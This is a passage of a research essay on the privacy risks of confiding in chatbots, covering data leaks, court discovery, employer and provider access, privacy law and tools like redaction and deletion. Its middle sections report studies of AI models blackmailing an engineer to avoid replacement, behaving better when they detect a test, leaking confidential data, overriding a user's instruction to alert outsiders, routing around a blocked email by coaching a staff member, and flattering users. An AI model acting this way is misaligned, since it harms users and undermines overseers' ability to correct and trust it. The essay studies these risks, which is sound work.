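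Twenty million is a small part of the "many, many billions" of conversations that OpenAI retained, but regular users could easily be in the sample. Suppose there were 20 billion conversations to choose from, so that OpenAI picked one in a thousand. A person with 461 conversations, the average for Karnam's donors, would have a chance of

1 − 0.999⁴⁶¹ ≈ 37%

of having at least one in the sample. Removing names helps, but it cannot reliably disguise somebody whose story is recognisable without one.

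The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI removed too much. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) alleges that the company deleted or compressed billions of conversations and redacted the 20 million so heavily that they became unusable. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false" and says it is protecting its users (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). Ryan Kriger, a lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argues that a company that cared about privacy would not have collected so much. No one has publicly reported that the publishers' lawyers leaked a conversation or identified a user.

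### Chat logs as evidence against their authors

People are much more exposed when a case is about them, because the court then knows whose conversation it is reading. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found at least 12 American cases in two years, both criminal and civil, that involved chatbot histories. Experts warned that the logs show people's thoughts and intentions unusually clearly. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes the newspaper's warning that companies and other opponents in civil lawsuits can also seek the logs.

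The newspaper's count of twelve cases is a minimum, since it includes only those the newspaper found, and police may read a suspect's conversations in an investigation that never reaches court. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to get the content from the provider, but they can also find it on a phone they have seized.

In these cases, people's private words became public under their own names. It is less clear whether to call this harm. A log that helps convict a violent man may protect someone else, but if a log embarrasses a woman in a dispute over money, perhaps only her opponent benefits.

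### Employers

People who use a chatbot through work may be giving their employer a copy of their conversations. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists workplace tools among the ways other people can access conversations. OpenAI lets administrators of Enterprise accounts decide how long to keep conversations, and Microsoft sells a tool that lets companies search what their staff typed to its Copilot assistant. An employer could therefore find out that an employee had asked the office chatbot about a lump in her breast.

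There is no public count of employers who have read such conversations, and no incident is as well documented as the leaks. Enterprise accounts, which are more open to employers, were exempt from both the preservation order and the 20 million sample, so the newspaper's lawyers had less access to them.

### The provider's own use

The company that runs a chatbot has the easiest access to its conversations, and may use them to train new models or choose advertisements. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would soon use people's conversations with its assistant to personalise posts and ads. The assistant had more than a billion monthly users, but the change excluded those in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Meta promised not to target ads using conversations about subjects such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Nobody has shown that the change harmed a particular user,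 but such harm would be hard to detect because people rarely learn why they saw an ad.

Training on private conversations is riskier if the model can repeat them. The South Korean company Scatter Lab built a chatbot called Iruda partly from about 9.4 billion private messages, which some 600,000 people had uploaded to its relationship-analysis apps. After Iruda's launch in December 2020, users noticed that it sometimes produced what looked like real names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew it within weeks, and South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company about 103 million won (roughly $93,000) in 2021. The messages were between people, but a company could make the same mistake with chatbot logs. ChatGPT's consumer users can choose in the settings whether OpenAI trains on their conversations.

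People may also read conversations to improve a model. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action claiming that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has yet decided whether the claim is true.

Some operators pass conversations to advertising and analytics companies through the ordinary tracking software on their websites. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined 42 chatbot websites, some for general use and others for health, law or education. They modified a browser to trace each data transfer to the user action that triggered it. Half of the sites sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' exact words.

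Many chatbots title a conversation by summarising it, so a title could be as revealing as "Hiding drinking from wife". Many of the sites also sent trackers the user's email address, which would let a tracking company connect the title to a person. The study shows that the data left the sites, but not what the recipients did with it. Half of the sites also does not mean half of all users, since some chatbots are far more popular than others.

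### What the law protects

The US Supreme Court decided in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) that federal courts cannot normally force a licensed psychotherapist to reveal what a patient said in treatment. Chatbots are not licensed, so their users do not have this privilege, even if they tell a chatbot the same things they would tell a therapist. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) makes the same point about conversations about legal worries and health.

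Some users wrongly believe that HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covers all chatbots, but whether it applies also depends on who holds the information. If a man tells his doctor through a clinic's website that he drinks a bottle of wine a night, HIPAA protects that message, but it usually doesn't protect the same sentence typed into a general chatbot. It can apply to a chatbot provided by a clinic or health insurer, because the company that runs the chatbot is then handling patients' records for the clinic or insurer.

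Other American laws fill some of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. In 2023 it made BetterHelp, an online counselling service, pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' data with companies such as Facebook after promising to keep it private. Washington State protects health data that HIPAA does not cover, and a 2025 Utah law restricts the sale and sharing of what users tell mental health chatbots. A user's protection therefore depends partly on where they live and what the company promised.

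The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data rather than to particular kinds of organization, so it covers a chatbot company as well as a clinic. A company needs a legal basis to use anyone's personal data. Data about health, religion or sex life is subject to stricter conditions, often including explicit consent. People can also have their data erased. After a breach, the company normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In 2025 Italy's regulator fined the developer of the companion app Replika €5 million, partly because it lacked a valid legal basis for using personal data.

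These rights still fall short of a therapist's confidentiality. The right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, and the GDPR does not stop European courts or police from obtaining conversations under their own laws. A GDPR fine can also punish a careless company without helping the people whose secrets have already leaked. In December 2021, Finland's regulator fined Vastaamo €608,000 under the GDPR for its failures. The extortionist had emailed the patients more than a year earlier, and the company was already bankrupt.

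## What could a misaligned assistant do with what it has been told?

A thief or a court has to get hold of a conversation before using it, but a misaligned assistant has already read it. The case for worrying about this has four steps:

1. People tell assistants personal things in very large numbers.
2. The model holds these facts and can infer others, so it can work out where a person is vulnerable.
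3. The model pursues some aim that its developers and users did not intend.
4. It serves that aim by using what it knows to persuade people, make them dependent or threaten them.

The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good. About a third of the ChatGPT conversations that regular users donated contained personal data, and a model could recover roughly seven facts from one simulated conversation about mental health. The last two steps are harder to test because nobody can determine a model's aims from a transcript. Researchers instead put models in invented situations and record what the models do.

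An unintended aim may be a harmful habit left by training, such as agreeing with people too readily, or a plan that the model forms against the people it serves and conceals. Hidden plans have received more attention, but there is stronger evidence for harmful habits.

### Private facts as a threat

The best-known test of whether a model will use personal information as leverage is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report released with the model in May 2025. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

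Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did this in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when the new system seemed to have different values. Anthropic researchers later tested other companies' models in similar scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail too.

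The 84% figure depends heavily on the set-up, because Anthropic deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) calls the test "highly contrived" but says it did show that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning.

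The engineer also had not confided in the model, which learned of the affair from the emails. The test therefore shows that a model can use a private fact to pressure someone, but not whether it would use something a person had told it in confidence.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute make a more general criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which relied too much on anecdotes and too little on control conditions. They think the blackmail test is relatively weak evidence of a model's propensity (what it tends to do), as opposed to its capability (what it can do), because the model might have behaved differently in a less contrived scenario. They compare this to an actor playing someone who betrays people, which tells us nothing about how the actor behaves at home.

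This is a good reason not to treat 84% as a forecast. The comparison with an actor is less reassuring, because a model with an email account can send real blackmail emails even if it is "playing a role".

### Why newer models score zero

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why the Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and left out tool use. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing as an AI in science fiction might. In one related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

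This partly supports the comparison with an actor, but it also suggests that a real inbox with enough drama could set off the same behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

- Without extra training, the rate was 22%.
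- Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced it only to 15%.
- When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%.
- A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice, worked about as well as the best of the larger sets.

In a separate experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

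The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. That is a large improvement, but there are two reasons to doubt that a score of zero means the models would not blackmail anyone.

Anthropic trained both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem without fixing it. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved considerably more often than later models did.

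A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 voiced this suspicion in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, according to Fortune (2025). In a passage from Haiku 4.5's system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish full results for the blackmail scenarios. The model had remarked so often that it was being tested that the company did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

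Researchers can partly check this by suppressing the internal activity that corresponds to suspecting a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that patterns associated with "fake or suspicious content" became active when Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail emails. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing signs of test awareness raised the model's blackmail rate from zero to about 7%. The suppression may also disturb the model in other ways, so 7% may not be its true rate. But the result suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising a test.

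### Leaks are more common than threats

Models disclose private information far more often than they threaten anyone with it. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in thousands of harmless-looking workplace scenarios. The model could do the job safely in every scenario, but each included facts that might lead it into one particular kind of misconduct. In one, an assistant that summarised hospital records was falling behind as ambulances arrived, and had a tool that could upload records to an outside service.

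Models blackmailed somebody in 0.3% of the scenarios designed to tempt them to do so, disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the disclosure scenarios, and deceived somebody in 37.0% of the deception scenarios. Each scenario contained a temptation, so these rates don't apply to everyday work. Chen and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify misconduct, although they had people check some of its judgements.

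Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training covers blackmail clearly, while privacy is often ambiguous and the harm from a leak is indirect and delayed. The models also seemed better at judging which action was safe than at acting safely. GPT-4.1 picked the risky action 13.5% of the time when it only had to choose between a safe action and a risky one, but took the risky action 20% of the time when it had to carry out the task.

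*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models trained on records of AI agents carrying out tasks under harmless instructions. After training, the models' rate of leaking rose from 4.6% to 11.0% or 15.5%, depending on which model had produced the records, while their rate of blackmail stayed close to zero.

A model may also leak information for reasons many people would admire. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company. Marcus had paid himself $35,000 without his investors' knowledge. In some runs, the model helped him hide the payment. In at least one run, it sent facts from his files to a lawyer and then warned the investors, although Marcus had told it to stop. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse to help in such cases and should not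 act as enforcers of the law.

Most people would have little sympathy for Marcus. But a model that reports wrongdoing has to be right about it, and people tell chatbots only one side of things that look like wrongdoing. For example, a woman who asks how to move money out of a joint account may be defrauding her husband or escaping from him.

### Persuasion with personal data

Personal data made a model more persuasive in one well-known experiment, but large studies have found that it adds little. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent had demographic information about the participant.

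When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. If someone had a 50% chance of reaching a given level of agreement after debating a person, this would raise it to about 65%. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher than in debates between two people, a difference that could have been due to chance.

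The 81.7% combines two changes, from a human opponent to a model and from no data to some. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the figure in the journal version, 81.2%, as the gain over a persuader without personal data, but the preprint's comparison was with human opponents. We can estimate the effect of the data alone by dividing one odds ratio by the other:

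1.817 / 1.213 ≈ 1.50.

Personal data therefore raised the odds by about 50%. The published confidence interval and p-value suggest that the true effect could be anywhere from almost no increase to more than a doubling of the odds.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that these methods matter more than personalisation or model size. The methods worked by getting models to put more information into their arguments, but they also made that information less accurate.

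The 51% figure is a gain in the size of the opinion shift, while Salvi's 81.7% refers to odds, so the two can't be compared directly. If an ordinary model shifts opinion by 10 points on average, a 51% gain would make that about 15 points.

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones only in the second study, while messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. If mistargeted messages generally do worse, a model that relied on a user's lie could be less persuasive than one with no information about them. People who gave false details to pushy chatbots in the London experiment may also have protected themselves in this way.

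People who like a chatbot won't necessarily do what it asks. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments on charitable giving that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality. The variations affected people's trust in the chatbot and how much empathy they felt, but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

If generic arguments work almost as well as tailored ones, a misaligned model could still be dangerously persuasive, but little of that power would come from what people had confided. However, Salvi's GPT-4 was given only demographic facts, and a persuader learns much less from hearing that a man is 45 and has a degree than from hearing that he is terrified his wife will leave. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model persuades people better when it is given such secrets, or when it talks to them over months rather than in a single conversation.

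### Flattery and dependence

What people confide can also change how a model responds to them, without any plan on the model's part. One risk is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of good advice. Kwok and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of sycophancy. Kelley and Riedl found that giving a model information about the user made it more deferential and made its emotional tone match the user's more closely. Li and others found that models were more sycophantic when the current message was emotional.

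Neither study shows whether what a user confided earlier affects the reply to a later, unrelated message. Kwok and colleagues tested this by keeping the current message the same and changing the history before it. They had a language model play 42 invented people, each with a topic, such as family or career, and a vulnerability, such as a fear of abandonment. For each history, each invented person had three conversations with each of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

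The histories came in two pairs. In the first pair, both users ended by confiding painful things, but one had worked up to this gradually while the other had done it from the start. In the second pair, both users ended with everyday facts, but one had begun by confiding in the assistant while the other had never done so. Kwok and colleagues then added the same test messages, at four levels of intimacy, to each history. They compared the replies on 26 kinds of behaviour, using ratings from other language models.

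That gave 4 × 26 × 4 × 2 = 832 comparisons, of which 119 (14.3%) showed a significant difference. The researchers corrected for the number of tests, so only about 6 of the 119 should be false alarms.

The conversation history most often affected "framing", or whether the model accepts or challenges the user's view of a situation. Framing differed in 18 of 32 comparisons. In one example, a user mentioned focusing on work and climbing. After a gradual build-up, one model called this focus "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy". After a conversation that had been intimate throughout, the same model called it a "shield" against what the user was really feeling.

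So flattery did not simply increase as users disclosed more. In this example, the model that had been told more accepted the user's account less readily. Its interpretation may have been right, but the user had not asked for one.

The differences seemed to depend on how much intimate material had built up. Changing both the depth and the number of intimate messages made a difference in 85 of 416 comparisons (20.4%), but changing only the deepest disclosure or the order of the disclosures made little difference. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of depth, duration and recency.

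The effect also outlasted the intimate part of the conversation. When users went from everyday facts to painful disclosures and back, 38 combinations of model and behaviour showed a difference from conversations that had stayed shallow. After four more everyday messages, 30 of the 38 still did, though the typical difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size. One user told GPT-5.6 Sol about having panic attacks, then moved on to practical matters. When the user later mentioned needing to find a project rubric, the model advised them to stop if searching for it "starts another panic attack".

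Some people would find this thoughtful and others intrusive, but Kwok and colleagues did not ask any real users. The experiment shows that confiding in an assistant can change its later advice, but not whether the advice becomes worse.

The models look more worrying when compared with people. Kwok and colleagues applied the same ratings to eight models and to human supporters in a collection of emotional support conversations. All eight models scored higher than the humans on agreeing with the user and on trying to keep the conversation going. A model that does this could make people dependent on it even if that isn't its goal. Fang and others (2025), whom Kwok and colleagues cite, linked heavier chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence, but lonely people may also use chatbots more.

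### Does a model need anyone to confide in it?

An agent with access to the internet can find personal information that nobody has told it. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a post attacking his character. In his first account, Shambaugh wrote that the agent had searched the internet for his personal information and used what it found against him.

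This is the closest thing to a real case of a model using personal facts to pressure someone, but it is unclear how far the agent acted on its own. In a later post, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh said it was entirely possible that somebody had told the agent to retaliate. According to another post, copied by Longterm Wiki, the person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment.

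Shambaugh had never confided in the agent, just as the engineer in Anthropic's test had never confided in Claude. If models can find what they need in emails and on the web, persuading people to tell chatbots less would not remove the danger, but it would still help protect information that exists nowhere else. In DuckDuckGo's survey, about a third of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from someone close to them or from a professional, and an agent could not have found much of that with a search engine.

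Ordinary misuse may also matter more than misalignment, because criminals already use private information for extortion, while there is no public record of an assistant deciding by itself to blackmail a user with something the user had told it. The man who extorted Vastaamo's patients did it without AI, and today he could find models that would help him. In two simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro helped a malicious user. In one, it searched an ex-wife's files for material to use in a settlement and then cleared the evidence. In the other, it found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member.

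That is a strong reason to deal with misuse first, but a fault in a popular model would be present in every copy at once, whereas a thief has to obtain each set of records. If the fault affected one conversation in a million, and a billion people each had one conversation a week, it would appear about 1,000 times a week.

### Users with access to secrets

Threatening a typical user would gain a misaligned model very little. A teacher who confides an affair can't stop a company from retraining or replacing the model, or give it more computing power, but an engineer at the company might be able to. The danger of such threats is therefore greatest for a fairly small group, such as the staff of AI developers and the officials who regulate them. These people may also use assistants all day, and the assistants may have access to their messages and files.

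In the most relevant test, Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 play Atlas, an assistant to a research team at a fictional version of Anthropic. Another AI played the staff. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to overstate how well a new model resisted misuse. It raised this with its managers, who said they had looked into the matter and were satisfied. When Atlas later tried to email outside auditors, the system blocked the message.

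Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who had shared her worries with it. In its hidden reasoning, it described her as "scared but possibly willing to act". It sent her evidence she would not have found on her own, told her that outside researchers were relying on the misleading result, and said that a human could post in a channel closed to AI systems. It also told her it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower and warned her about the risk to her job. It then helped her write a post that looked like an innocent question about methods.

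Atlas did not threaten anyone, and its concern was legitimate. Lynch and colleagues saw moral conflict in its reasoning rather than calculated manipulation. But Jenny had told Atlas about her fears, and this helped it judge whether she might take an action it could not take itself. A model with worse motives could use the same information in the same way.

It is unclear how often this happens. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to detect this kind of coaching, so they counted only the runs in which a model itself sent confidential information outside the company, which were 9 of 260 (about 3%) across 13 models. They had also deliberately searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, and Atlas's system prompt included the instruction to "do the right thing, even when it's hard".

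No comparable test with government officials appears to exist. An official could be at risk without revealing anything classified. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with gambling debts, or with a minister they have come to despise, has shown how they might be pressured or manipulated. A foreign intelligence service would want the same information and already knows how to use it, so for now stolen chat records are probably a greater danger to officials than a misaligned model.

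## What protects people without silencing them?

People could avoid most of these dangers by telling chatbots nothing personal, but some of them would then get help later or not at all. Other protections, such as removing names or deleting records, let people keep talking while reducing the chance that what they disclose will harm them.

### What people would lose

Some of the best evidence that a chatbot can bring people to treatment comes from the National Health Service, which lets adults with anxiety or depression refer themselves for talking therapy. Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues evaluated Limbic, a chatbot that takes people through the referral, in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*. In data on nearly 130,000 patients, self-referrals rose by 15% after services introduced Limbic, compared with 6% at services that used a standard web form. The rise was especially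 large among bisexual and non-binary people, according to *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, and people from gender minorities valued being able to ask for help without a human judging them.

The services were not randomly assigned to use Limbic or a form, so other differences between the services may explain part of the gap. Habicht and colleagues work for the company that makes Limbic.

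Many young people already take their problems to general chatbots. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these, 63.3% had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way, though they may have told somebody about the problem itself. Only 54 of the 184 users in the main analysis had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months. Some of the other 130 will have had a counsellor or a problem that needed no doctor, but for some the chatbot may have been the only source of advice.

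In a 2026 survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries, more found it easy to discuss personal issues with friends (68%) or parents (61%) than with a chatbot (51%) or a psychologist (37%), according to Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*. People without a friend or parent to talk to would therefore lose the most if they stopped confiding in chatbots. *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* reports interviews with adolescents who hurt themselves, many of whom used AI to discuss things they would not usually tell others. Many felt like a burden to other people. One said of a chatbot, "It's almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human."

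### Relief and dependence

Confiding in a chatbot can bring some relief. The review *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment in which young adults who were fairly worked up felt less negative after venting with an AI's help. The evidence on lasting benefits is less clear. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 people and found an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations in problems such as depression and anxiety. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.004 to 0.59, so the average benefit could be close to zero. The effect in a new setting could plausibly range from −0.85, a serious harm, to 1.67.

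Chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy seem to help with depression but not anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports a reduction of 0.40 standard deviations in depression across ten studies, and practically no change in anxiety (0.03) across eight. These averages don't isolate the effect of disclosure, since a chatbot that teaches someone to plan their week could relieve depression even if they never confide in it.

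A chatbot may also be a poor replacement for company. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 new students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). But *CoMPASS* (2026) cites a study in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

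Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who disclosed more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links had a standardised size of about 0.15, so by this route someone one standard deviation higher in disclosure would have well-being lower by

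0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations.

That is a tiny difference. The second survey also measured disclosure, time with others and well-being at the same time, so people may have confided in a chatbot because they were already isolated. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) likewise found that companionship use was associated with lower well-being among people who disclosed a lot, but 61% of the high-disclosure conversations concerned emotional distress, so many of these users were presumably unhappy before they began chatting.

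Two further experiments give mixed evidence on dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships over five days. Participants felt closer to it each day, and in two of the three groups they became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. All three groups used a chatbot, so the study cannot show that the chatbot caused the change.

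### Warnings and redaction

A tool could protect people by catching identifying details before they send a message. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Vicente Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT's interface with a warning panel that appeared when a user tried to send a name, an email or home address, a phone number, a date of birth or a Social Security number. The user could replace the detail with a label or a fake value, make some details vaguer, or send the message unchanged. The detection software ran in the user's browser.

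Ten computer science students used the interface for tasks such as searching a housing contract, first without the panel and a few days later with it. Without the panel, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and nobody used labels, fake values or vaguer wording. With the panel, eight students anonymised at least some of what it flagged. They mostly kept details they thought the chatbot needed.

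By design, the panel did not flag health and financial details, and only one student searched for things it had missed. Four others noticed missed details, or suspected there were more, and did nothing. People may therefore come to assume that anything a tool does not flag is safe. The study was also very small and used fictional personal data, and every student had completed a practice session before the panel appeared.

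Li, Xiao and Li (2026) ran a larger, randomised test in *Disclose with Care*. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group submitted their transcripts unchanged, a second could edit theirs freely, and a third could edit theirs with an AI that underlined identifying details and suggested a placeholder or vaguer wording.

The AI-aided group removed 41.2% of its identifiers. The group that edited freely ended up with 2.6% more, because some people added detail. Answers remained about as relevant and clear in all three groups, so people could remove identifying details without saying less about the subject.

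The comparison with the unedited group looks even better, at 0.107 identifiers per message against 0.247, but editing explains only part of that gap. If the AI-aided group removed 41.2%, it must have started with about

0.107 / (1 − 0.412) ≈ 0.18 per message,

which is already a quarter below the unedited group. Participants knew in advance that an AI would check the transcript, which may have made them more careful, or the groups may have differed by chance.

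The people who had disclosed the most removed the smallest share. The top quarter started with an average of 13.3 identifiers and removed 36%, which would leave eight or nine, and that may be more than enough to identify someone. The tool also sent the transcript to OpenAI's models to find the identifiers, so editing could hide details from the researchers but not from OpenAI. When the researchers then asked for the unedited transcripts, everyone in the two editing groups agreed. They may have trusted the researchers, or they may have edited mainly because the software suggested it.

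Software is much better at removing names than at disguising stories that reveal who someone is. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested eight techniques on 1,300 made-up prompts. The best practical combination handled some requests on the user's device and redacted and rephrased the rest before sending them. It leaked 0.6% of explicit personal details, but 43.6% in prompts that implied who the person was. *RedacBench* (2026) found that redaction tools often miss sensitive facts that a reader could infer, or remove so much that the text becomes less useful. A tool that deletes names would do little for the hospital worker in the most revealing conversation that Wang and colleagues simulated.

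A warning panel built into the assistant does not protect users from a dishonest operator, who can remove it or make it label a question about salary as safe. A separate browser extension would not depend on the operator's honesty, but it would have access to every message, so the user would have to trust its maker instead.

### Whether privacy controls make people more open

People seem to want a delete button more than any other privacy control. In a 2026 study, Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support to imagine a chatbot with a particular control. Participants rated how the control would affect their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel and how much they expected it to help. Each person rated four of nine controls.

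The table shows each control's odds of a higher rating compared with a chatbot that let users delete individual conversations. A value of 1 means the odds were the same, and 0.25 means they were a quarter as high.

| Control | Willingness | Feeling protected | Expected help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Chat without saving it to the account history | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
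| Use without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Turn memory off | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Require a second proof of identity at login | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Opt out of model training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Process everything on the device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Kwesi and colleagues conclude that on-device processing and the training opt-out reduced willingness, but the figures show this only in comparison with deletion. They do not show whether people would prefer a chatbot with no controls.

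On-device processing may offer the strongest technical protection in the table, but many participants did not understand it. One thought it meant continuing the conversation on another device. Others understood it but worried that the chatbot would be less clever. The second proof of identity made people feel safe from a "snoopy spouse", but some said they would not bother with it when they were distressed.

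About a third of participants (116) said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, would let them be more honest. About a third (121) doubted that the controls would work as promised, and 40 said both. Participants were answering about an imaginary chatbot, but if they predicted their own behavior correctly, a delete button could get people to disclose more even when the company deletes nothing. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research on this "control paradox", in which giving people more control over their data can lead them to take more risk.

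### Keeping less

Deleting conversations soon after they happen limits how much a thief can steal, although nobody appears to have measured how much harm this prevents. If someone uses a chatbot at a steady rate for two years, a company that deletes everything after 30 days will hold about 4% of their conversations, and a thief who copies the database will get only those. But a court can order a company to stop deleting, as happened to OpenAI in 2025, and an intruder who stays in the system can read each new conversation as it arrives. Deletion also doesn't stop a dishonest operator or a misaligned model from using the information straight away.

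Turning memory off may slightly reduce what people disclose. In the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, some participants used a chatbot that received a summary of their earlier conversations, while others used one that started afresh each day. Participants averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation with memory and 3.04 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Disclosures per conversation also rose faster over the five days in the memory group. Both groups rated their conversations as equally intimate, so participants apparently did not notice these differences.

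Memory made no difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or how useful they found it, so they lost little by turning it off. But five short conversations on set topics are a weak test of what memory offers someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year. Old conversations also stay in storage after memory is turned off.

A model that runs entirely on the user's phone or computer doesn't need to send conversations to a company, so there is no central database to steal. Anyone who can unlock the device may still be able to read the conversations, and a dishonest app can send them elsewhere. Models that fit on a phone are also weaker than those in data centres.

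Encryption that shuts out the provider is harder for a chatbot than for a messaging app, because the model has to process the message. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with scrambled data without unscrambling it, but so far it has been much too slow for everyday use with large models. A more practical option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *LLM-Redactor* recommends this when the content itself could identify someone. Apple announced a related design in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones.

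Sealed hardware can protect conversations from the provider's staff and many thieves, although researchers have broken into some of these chips when they had physical access. It does not protect against hostile instructions in the system prompt, because the model still follows them inside the sealed area. It also does not protect against a misaligned model, which can still read the conversation.

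### Limiting who can ask and who can read

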